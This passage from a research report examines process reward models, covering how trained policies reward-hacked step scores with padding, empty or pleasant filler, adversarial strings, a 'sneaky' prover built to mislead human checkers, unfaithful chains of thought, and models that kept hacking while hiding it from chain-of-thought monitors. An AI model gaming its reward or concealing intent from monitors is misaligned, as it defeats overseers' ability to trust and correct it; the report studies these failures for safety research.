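Graders trained on these chains chose better among eight solutions to logic problems. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with one base model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another. Little of this improvement carried over to mathematics. With 20,000 training examples, the first model's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still far below the scores of graders trained on mathematical solutions. The errors in the chains come from templates and may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

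### Which graders can claim human endorsement?

The table compares several graders by who or what judged the reasoning they were trained on. The ProcessBench scores come from different studies and starting models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Source of the labels | What a label records | Did people judge the steps? | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's labelers | The step is sound and easy to check | Yes | 56.5 |
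| OpenAI's labelers and answer checks (Gan and colleagues) | Soundness for some solutions, the result for others | For some solutions | 65.8 |
| A language model acting as judge (Zhang and colleagues) | The step looks right to the model | No | 46.5 |
| A language model's probabilities (Gadetsky and colleagues) | The step looks right to the model | No | 48 |
| Sampled completions (Zhang and colleagues) | A model can still reach the answer | No | 40.1 |
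| Final answers (Jia, Fang and colleagues) | The solution reached the answer | No | 40.2 |

The claim that a process reward model rewards reasoning humans approved is strongest for OpenAI's original model and later graders trained on the same labels. It is weaker for DeepMind's model, which began as an outcome reward model and learned from fewer than 10,000 human step labels.

In 2026, Gan's team measured how much human labels still contribute to a grader. They trained one on a fifth of OpenAI's human-labeled dataset and three times as many solutions labeled by outcome. Without the human labels, the grader's accuracy at choosing solutions fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but its score for finding errors fell from 65.8 to 56.2. The average accuracy of a policy trained with the grader also fell, from 65.4% to 61.6%.

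Selection accuracy alone would have hidden most of this difference. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten graders choose among eight solutions to each problem in three mathematics sets. The graders' average accuracies ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, although some had learned from human labels, some from sampled completions and one without labels. A grader's success at picking right answers is therefore almost no evidence that it judges the steps by a human standard.

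A grader can learn to find mistakes without human labels. Fan and colleagues' grader scored as high as 85.2 using only outcome labels. If the only goal is to find false statements, human approval may be unnecessary in mathematics, where a proof checker can be more reliable than a person.

Without the labelers, though, developers also lose the requirement that a step be easy to check. When labels come from sampling, a step scores well if a model can finish the problem from it, even if a reader can't follow the step. OpenAI's labelers would have rejected such a step. A developer could include the 30-second rule in a model judge's instructions, but people would then need to confirm that the model's judgments match what a person can verify in 30 seconds.

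The automatic methods are also least available for problems where human approval would matter most. Sampled completions, the search for the first error and training on final answers all need an answer key, which a policy question or a disputed medical case may not have. For such problems, developers can ask people or a model to judge the steps, or use a model's own probabilities, as Gadetsky's team did. Only asking people produces the endorsement that OpenAI described.

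## Whether step scores resist reward hacking

OpenAI warned in 2023 that a model trained on outcomes might learn to exploit its reward, and presented process supervision as the safer method. In later experiments, models exploited step scores too. A model trained on the sum of its step scores can raise its reward by adding pointless steps, and one trained on the lowest score can do so by writing almost nothing. The remedies that worked best limited the reward for extra steps or brought back some checks of the final answer.

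### OpenAI's evidence from selecting solutions

The only direct evidence in the 2023 paper concerns the easiest fifth of the test problems. As the generator wrote more solutions to these 100 problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly, while the PRM's accuracy held up. Lightman and colleagues called the PRM "highly robust" on these samples.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also includes mistakes that its PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver has to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favorable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6, and the PRM scored the faulty step as correct. Bob's bag holds two balls of the color Alice moved, so there are ten favorable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM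 also accepted an equation that the generator had simplified on only one side, and a long division with missing zeros. The generator had never been trained on the PRM's scores, so these were ordinary mistakes rather than reward hacking.

An early stage of OpenAI's data collection hinted at what training against step scores might produce. Labelers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. OpenAI changed the procedure, but the scoring rule that worked best still gave neutral steps full credit.

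### Why training is a harder test than selection

If the generator writes a particular solution with probability *p*, the chance that best-of-*N* returns it is at most *N* × *p*. With OpenAI's 1,860 attempts per problem, a misleading solution that turns up once in a million attempts would appear in only about one set of attempts in 540. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each high score makes the generator more likely to write that kind of solution again, so a rare exploit can become its usual output.

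Researchers measure how far a method shifts a model's outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. For best-of-*N*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the formula

KL = ln *N* − (*N* − 1) ÷ *N*

With *N* = 1,860 the shift is about 6.5, and doubling the number of attempts adds only about 0.7. Reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The distances aren't fully comparable, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that for the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning both improves a model and exploits its reward more slowly than best-of-*N* does.

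### What a model can gain under each scoring rule

The way a developer combines step scores determines which exploits pay. The table compares three invented responses to the same problem.

| Response | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 each | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| The same five steps and ten more at 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| One harmless sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

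Padding the solution from five steps to 15 triples the sum, lowers the product and leaves the minimum unchanged. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards a model receives, so a developer who simply gives the PRM score as a reward after each step is using the sum. The product and the minimum remove the incentive to pad, but they give the highest reward to a sentence that doesn't attempt the problem. This hardly matters in best-of-*N* selection, because a generator rarely writes such a sentence when asked for a solution, but it matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn to write one every time.

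### Searching one step at a time

Searching with a PRM puts more optimization pressure on its scores than using it to choose among finished solutions, even without training the generator. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested beam search, in which the generator proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the generator continues from the highest-scoring ones.

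They had first trained a PRM on OpenAI's human labels and found that even best-of-*N* easily exploited it. They suspected that the labels transferred poorly because the labeled solutions came from GPT-4, while their own generator was a version of Google's PaLM 2, so they used sampled labels instead. If they were right, a PRM's robustness with one generator is weak evidence that it will be robust with another. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, since it gradually turns the generator into a different model from the one whose solutions people labeled.

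With little computation, beam search solved many more MATH problems than best-of-*N*. Its advantage shrank as computation increased, and it often ended up solving fewer. On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate with more computation, while best-of-*N* did not. Some of the solutions beam search found ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On moderately hard problems, beam search continued to do better, probably because the generator seldom reached a right answer without guidance. Snell and colleagues also tried a more powerful search that looked several steps ahead before scoring, but it generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

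*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to overestimation. A search that keeps the highest-scoring steps favors those whose scores are too high by chance. If equally good steps have independent scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of four will be overrated by about 0.10 on average, and the highest-scoring of 64 by about 0.23. A wider search therefore selects more strongly for the PRM's errors at every step.

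### Repeated steps and summed rewards

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using answer checks as the reward, then added a learned grader's scores. Their PRM had been trained from sampled completions.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
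| Answer check and ORM score | 30.6% |
| Answer check and summed PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check and PRM scores with both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and the model deteriorated further after that. It had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing. One response began with headings that the PRM scored above 0.9 and continued with steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave those steps only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the response still collected 146 points. A right answer was worth 5 points in the main experiments, and a thousand steps at 0.15 would earn 150. Much of this failure therefore came from adding up the scores, since the PRM had correctly rated the later steps as poor.

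The ORM did no harm in the same experiment, probably because it scores a solution only once, so repetition can't increase its reward. It didn't help either, since the answer check already supplied more accurate information. This comparison goes against the idea that step scores are inherently harder to exploit, at least when a developer sums them.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, which they called Clip and Delta:

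- Clip: reward = min(step score − threshold, 0)
- Delta: reward = score of this step − score of the next step

With Clip, steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it lose points, so adding steps can't raise the total. With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, leaving only the score of the first step. From any later step onward, the rewards add up to that step's own score plus the reward for the answer, whatever the scores of the steps in between. This is close to MONA's condition that an action should get no credit for later rewards, except that each step still gets credit for the final answer.

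Simpler fixes were less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, some repetitive solutions could still score higher than the original under either a fixed penalty per step or a length correction. Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, but the resulting model was less than one percentage point better than the one trained on answer checks alone.

### Rewarding the weakest step

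Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, applied the minimum rule to training. Under their method, a step gets credit equal to the lowest score from that step onward, and steps after the weakest one get no credit. They approximate this by reweighting the scores:

adjusted score of step *i* = *r*ᵢ × *e*^(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σ *e*^(−*r*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the original score and *T* controls how strongly the lowest scores dominate. At the paper's setting of *T* = 0.1, a step scored 0.2 gets about 1,100 times the weight of a step scored 0.9, so adding good-looking steps around a mistake hardly changes the total.

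Cheng's team trained their PRM on OpenAI's human labels, so their experiment is the closest test of the grader OpenAI recommended. They used about 8,000 MATH problems to train three policies. The table shows the average accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter policy on five sets of competition and technical problems.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores | About 30% by update 80 |
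| Answer checks | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, with answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training collapsed at update 25 under the summed reward. The PRM gave higher scores to steps that planned or commented than to steps that attempted a calculation, and summing widened the difference, so the policy learned to write about the problem without solving it.

Using the lowest step score kept training stable for over 200 updates and matched the accuracy of training with answer checks in about 30% as many updates. But at around update 270, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had started to write irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all, and the PRM gave these responses high scores because it scores steps from left to right, without information about whether anything will follow. The same failure occurred in every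 run that relied on the PRM alone, and Cheng and colleagues considered it inevitable with this type of PRM.

The 49.3% comes from the best version saved during training, before the failure. A developer can identify that version by checking answers against an answer key, even if the policy never trains on the key. On a task with no answer key, the rising scores would look like progress.

The last row of the table is the best result so far for training on OpenAI's human labels, which had brought no consistent gain in earlier experiments. However, 4.5 points of the five-point lead over answer checks come from a single contest, where the scores of 82.5% and 60.0% probably differ by nine problems out of 40. The other two policies led by 3.8 and 2.7 points. A modest number of answer checks made human step labels more useful and kept the policy from drifting into empty responses.

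### Training on step scores alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available PRMs by editing solutions, searching for text that would raise a flawed solution's score, and training a model on PRM scores without checking its answers. One PRM came from the Qwen team and two, of different sizes, from the company Skywork. The researchers used the lowest step score as the overall score for the Qwen model and the last step's score for the Skywork models, to match what each had learned to predict.

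For the first test, GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions or their problems. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the steps shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
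| Pairing the solution with another problem | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the problem | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the problem | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes of wording. They penalized changes that broke the logic less consistently, and many corrupted solutions kept high scores. However, a solution that already had a low score couldn't lose much, so the averages may understate how well the PRMs detect errors.

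The paper's account of mismatched problems contradicts these averages. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized solutions to the wrong problem, with most scores falling by about 0.8, and that Qwen largely failed to detect the mismatch. But in their summary statistics, Qwen's scores fell further on average, and Skywork's average drop was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which doesn't fit a typical drop of 0.8. It is therefore unclear which model detects mismatches better, and whether the broader claim that the two have opposite weaknesses holds. Qwen reacted more strongly to three of the four damaging edits.

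In the second test, the researchers used the PRM's gradients to find short strings of text that raised its scores for eight flawed solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, a 100-token string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and raised the average for eight other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores changed much less. The Qwen model's scores didn't rise at all, which fits with scoring a solution by its lowest step, because added text can't cancel a low score that is already there.

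That resistance did not carry over to training. Tiwari's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 2024 AIME problems, once with the Qwen PRM and once with the smaller Skywork PRM.

| PRM | Reward after training | Right answers | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% | One sentence announcing a step-by-step solution |

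With the Qwen PRM, the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 updates by no longer writing steps that could be wrong. Cheng's PRM, which was trained on human labels, failed in a similar way, so better correctness labels alone probably won't solve this. OpenAI's original labels could help in principle, because they distinguish neutral steps from useful ones. That distinction hardly mattered for selecting solutions, but it might matter more in training, where a policy can learn to write only neutral steps.

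With the Skywork PRM, Tiwari and colleagues asked how much of the higher reward came from style. They rewrote the trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems in different words while keeping the mathematics. The average scores were

- 0.246 for the untrained policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that reasoning improved, because the policy still got almost every training problem wrong. The researchers don't report scores for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so some of the 0.169 could be a general effect of rewording. However, rewording changed the larger Skywork model's scores very little in the first test.

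These results show that reinforcement learning can find a PRM's weaknesses even when no one is trying to attack it. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a leading company's training. The policy was small and the AIME problems were far too hard for it, so it wrote few correct solutions for the PRM to reward. The 2024 examination has only 30 problems, so the highest accuracy corresponds to about one right answer. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9, which is true of the Qwen run but higher than the Skywork figure in the detailed results. Because Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy on an ORM, their experiment can't show whether step scores are easier or harder to exploit than a learned outcome score.

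### Why accepting wrong steps is the costlier error

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that a PRM does more damage by accepting a wrong step than by rejecting a correct one, because a search or training method then pursues the wrong step. They found that Qwen's PRM accepted about 96% of correct steps on one benchmark but also 69% of wrong ones. They blame training data in which most steps are correct, such as OpenAI's, where 73% are.

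They prove a limit for best-of-*N* with a simplified grader that either accepts or rejects a whole solution. If a share *p* of the generator's solutions is right, and the grader accepts every right solution and a share *α* of the wrong ones, then with unlimited attempts the chance of selecting a right solution approaches

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *α*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.1, the limit is 71%. Halving *α* raises it to 83%, but generating more solutions does not raise it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions merely slows the search down, which is true only if the grader never accepts a wrong one. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions and rejects half of the correct ones, the limit falls from 71% to 56%.

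Their training method, PRISM, teaches a PRM to score a right step above a wrong one in the same position. It creates extra wrong examples without new human labels by taking a later step from a solution and presenting it too early. With PRISM, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from 4.3%. The method may cause some of those rejections, since a step that arrives early can also be a legitimate shortcut.

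A 1.5-billion-parameter policy that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the new PRM solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 31.2% for a policy trained on the original PRM. On the 500 MATH problems, the policy trained on the new PRM solved 15.8% and the other solved 14.2%, but the new PRM led to slightly worse results on two of the other four sets. The researchers don't report how the policy did before training. In Gao's experiments, an older Qwen model of the same size solved 50.2% of GSM8K problems before training. The models differ, but it's possible that both PRMs made the policy worse and PRISM only reduced the damage.

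### Repairing a PRM after finding its weaknesses

Another approach is to search for exploits and train the PRM to reject them. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct solutions and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the overall score. When the overall score was the average of Qwen's step scores, they found such edits for about 17% of 107 grade-school problems. The edits added fluent lines after the wrong answer that appeared to verify it. In a control test, padding with no content worked as well, so the added lines didn't need to be deceptive.

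If a solution has *k* steps and someone adds *m* more, its average score changes by

*m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) × (average of the added steps − average of the original steps)

Adding ten steps that average 0.95 to a five-step solution would raise its average step score from 0.76 to 0.89, but it couldn't raise the minimum. When Shihab and Afrin scored solutions by their lowest step score instead of the average, the number of successful edits fell from 44 to one. On harder problems from MATH, 19 edits still succeeded under the minimum, but the largest gain was 0.02, compared with 0.23 under the average.

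Training the PRM on some of these edits reduced the share of 54 unseen test problems with a successful edit from 15% to between 4% and 7%, and made the PRM better at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. But the worst remaining exploit kept between half and two-thirds of its original size. The worst exploit matters more than the average when training a policy, because the policy can learn to repeat whichever exploit earns the most reward. Shihab and Afrin also proved that the percentage of weaknesses repaired can't by itself guarantee anything about the worst one left. The repair used only one family of edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the PRM would resist a new kind.

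*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to turn right steps into convincing wrong ones while the PRM learns to detect them. The first model could keep producing new examples after the PRM has learned to reject the old ones. DeepSeek used a related approach when it retrained its proof verifier on proofs that were hard for the verifier to grade.

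Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy from the original model by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two. Experts disagree about how much this helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a larger penalty as a way to reduce exploitation at a given distance from the original model, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty raised the learned reward at a given distance without measurably improving true performance.

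Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative PRMs, which write out their checks before giving a verdict, would recognize empty or repetitive responses, but *ScalePRM* (2025) reports mixed results. A policy trained with such a grader sometimes added a second problem to its response, and the grader gave full marks for that problem instead of the assigned one. When the reward included the average step score, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. When the researchers divided each reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step. With a reward that avoided these failures, however, training on the generative PRM produced better results on competition mathematics than training on answer checks.

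### Answer checks have loopholes too

A policy can exploit a program that checks only the final answer, because the program ignores the rest of the response. When Cheng's team doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also used answer checks, training collapsed at update 365. Just before the collapse, the policy had begun to write long, highly repetitive responses that still passed the answer check and earned the full reward for a right answer. Repetition had taken over within five updates.

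The researchers withheld the reward from responses that a program identified as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect. Critics of process supervision fear a similar outcome, in which a model learns to hide bad intentions because its reasoning is penalized. The doubled step scores may have contributed to the collapse, so the answer check wasn't necessarily the only cause. Still, the responses passed that check, and the PRM missed them because its training data contained nothing similar.

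Other automatic checks are easier to exploit than a math answer key, as the trivial program tests in the MONA experiments showed. DeepSeek's decision to avoid PRMs for R1 therefore gives less guidance for tasks with weak automatic checks.

Few experiments have compared PRMs with learned outcome graders as training signals, which is the relevant comparison when there is no answer key. In DeepMind's 2022 study, training didn't collapse with either kind of grader. But the study ran five rounds of expert iteration, which optimized against its graders far less than later experiments did, where policies learned to exploit their graders over hundreds of updates.

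## Whether graded reasoning is readable and faithful

OpenAI expected process supervision to make reasoning more interpretable, which can mean either readable or faithful. Reasoning is readable, or legible, if a person can follow it and would notice a mistake. It is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Lightman and colleagues measured neither property in 2023. Later experiments suggest that making reasoning more readable reduces accuracy somewhat, and that penalizing a model for writing about misbehavior makes its reasoning less faithful. Neither result came from a math process reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's claim.

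### Readable text and faithful text

One of DeepMind's models wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that training on final answers gives a model no reason to write steps that make sense in standard English. The sentence is nonsense, but the calculation next to it, 6 × 2 = 12, may be exactly how the model reached its answer. If so, the text is faithful but hard to read. Conversely, a model that remembers the answer to the minibus problem could write four flawless steps that played no part in producing its answer.

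Step labels apply only to the text a model writes. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and that this matters most when a model might deceive people. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, which split the reasoning between separate components, but the generators in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments were not modular in this way.

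Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI later drew the same distinction in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) and chose to work on readability. They write that an explanation of a model's reasoning describes how the model thought, whether or not it was right, while a legible solution lets a reader check the result regardless of how the model found it. They considered correctness more important than understanding the model, especially when the stakes are high. Three of them, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and Jan Leike, had also worked on "Let's Verify Step by Step".

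### What readability costs

Kirchner and colleagues first tested how training only on final answers affects readability, using grade-school problems and models from the GPT-4 family. As training went on, the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. (OpenAI's instructions in 2023 had allowed about 30 seconds for a single step.) Half of the solutions were right, so guessing would have been correct half the time. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the starting model. With solutions from the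 trained model, they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check is most useful.

This supports part of OpenAI's 2023 argument, since training on outcomes did make the reasoning harder to follow. But the remedy Kirchner's team tested used no step labels. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict from a solution whether its answer was correct. They then trained the larger model, the prover, to write solutions the verifier would accept, correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far.

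The reward depends on whether the verifier scores a solution above the average for its batch. The table applies the researchers' formula to the helpful role, with invented verifier scores.

| Solution | Verifier score minus the average | Reward | Reward from an answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
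| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The pressure toward readable solutions comes from the third row, where a correct answer loses points if a weaker model can't easily verify it. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but training went less well.

By the end of training, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and people could check its solutions about as well as that model's. It solved fewer problems than the model trained only on answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In the terms of OpenAI's 2023 claim, this is a positive alignment tax.

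They thought their experiment might exaggerate the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and the reader's explanation. One model could instead reason in any form, and a second could rewrite the result as a clear proof. That might nearly eliminate the tax, but it would not improve faithfulness, because the reader would see a proof written by a different model after the first had found the answer.

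The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "let us define some useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. In another version, the team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, without checking answers, and people became no better at judging its solutions. That version most resembles training on a learned grader's scores alone, but the result comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers considered flawed.

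Readable solutions can also mislead. In one problem, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover laid out every step in order but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gave four gallons instead of three, so each paid $100 instead of $75. In the pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. The researchers had trained this prover to deceive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect. Still, a clear layout is evidently not enough to make an error easy to see.

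DeepSeek found a smaller loss of performance in a much stronger model. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by checking its answers, often mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek developed R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek's reward fixes only the most obvious problem. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, reports observations by Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research who reads the hidden reasoning of leading models. During training, words such as "marinade", "vantage" and "illusions" became far more common in that reasoning than in ordinary English. Schoen estimated that they had roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time, and otherwise nobody could be sure what they meant. One model wrote "disclaimer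 illusions" in the middle of a math problem and carried on, and DeepSeek's reward would have counted both words as good English.

Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes the hidden reasoning toward standard English. A monitor can't learn much from words with no settled meaning, which is a problem for those who want to leave reasoning ungraded for the sake of monitoring. OpenAI's 2023 labelers would have rejected steps containing such words, so a PRM trained on their labels might discourage them.

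The two measured losses of accuracy are evidence against the idea that making reasoning more readable also makes it more accurate, but neither experiment used step labels. The effect on accuracy also depends on how a developer uses the grader. Training a model to write readably can reduce accuracy, while choosing the most readable of several correct solutions does not.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause of the answer

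Faithfulness is harder to measure because researchers need to know what caused an answer before they can judge whether the text mentions it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A or an answer key embedded in the formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

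Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left it out was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity, and even a long, detailed argument may not show where the answer came from.

The Anthropic team also found that outcome-based reinforcement learning on difficult math and programming tasks at first made a model more likely to mention the hints it used, by 63% and 41% in relative terms on two sets of questions. The improvement stopped when the model was mentioning 28% and 20% of those hints. In a further experiment, the team rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six such setups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

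Nobody had penalized the model in that experiment for admitting that it used the hints, so reasoning can be unfaithful even without such a penalty. The experiment was a hard test of faithfulness, though, because the model could follow a hint without working anything out and had no need to write about it.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Reasoning that is only partly faithful can still be useful to a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to monitor OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor, although it was weaker than o3-mini. If that holds more generally, developers could use an older, better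 understood model to supervise a newer one.

Baker and colleagues made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and found that a little of this pressure could help. With too much, the model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks but stopped writing that it intended to, and the monitor lost most of its value.

Google came across the same effect by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

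| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes, but combined with the third they allow a rough estimate. If a given number of solutions contained 100 hacks at the start, and hacking rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks fell from 89 to about 80. On this estimate, the whole increase was in hacks that a reader of the reasoning would have missed. The estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany hacking, not to confirmed hacks.

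The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions of hacking, because in a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The quoted passage doesn't attribute the rise in hacking to the penalty, and models often hack more as training goes on. The penalty was also tested in only one small run, so the size of its effect could be much different in a leading model.

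Anthropic exposed reasoning to its reward on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error gave the reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and was limited to office work, tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, and a small number of science and technology tasks. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also left the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, open to grading, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

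Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes the reasoning, keeps the rest of the episode the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

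Exposing a model's reasoning to grading doesn't necessarily penalize honesty, and it is uncertain what these errors taught the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the accidents aren't the main reason. He thinks Anthropic's models don't sharply separate their private reasoning from their visible output, so training that grades the output also shapes the reasoning. If he is right, that would support Korbak and colleagues' warning about grading only the finished solution.

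### What developers now allow

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning. OpenAI has made the strongest public commitment. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* refers to a continuing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Taken literally, this rules out applying the process supervision OpenAI recommended in 2023 to a model's private reasoning. It doesn't rule out using a PRM to choose among finished solutions, or training a model on the steps of a proof that it writes for a reader.

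Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has been less firm. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its case that Mythos Preview was safe, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority. DeepSeek deliberately rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which is a mild form of grading the reasoning. Companies also need careful engineering to follow a policy against grading reasoning, since OpenAI has also graded some by mistake.

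OpenAI's results suggested that the danger was limited. OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase, and they succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models did worse when they reasoned for longer, and one 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Models that can't follow such simple instructions would presumably also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

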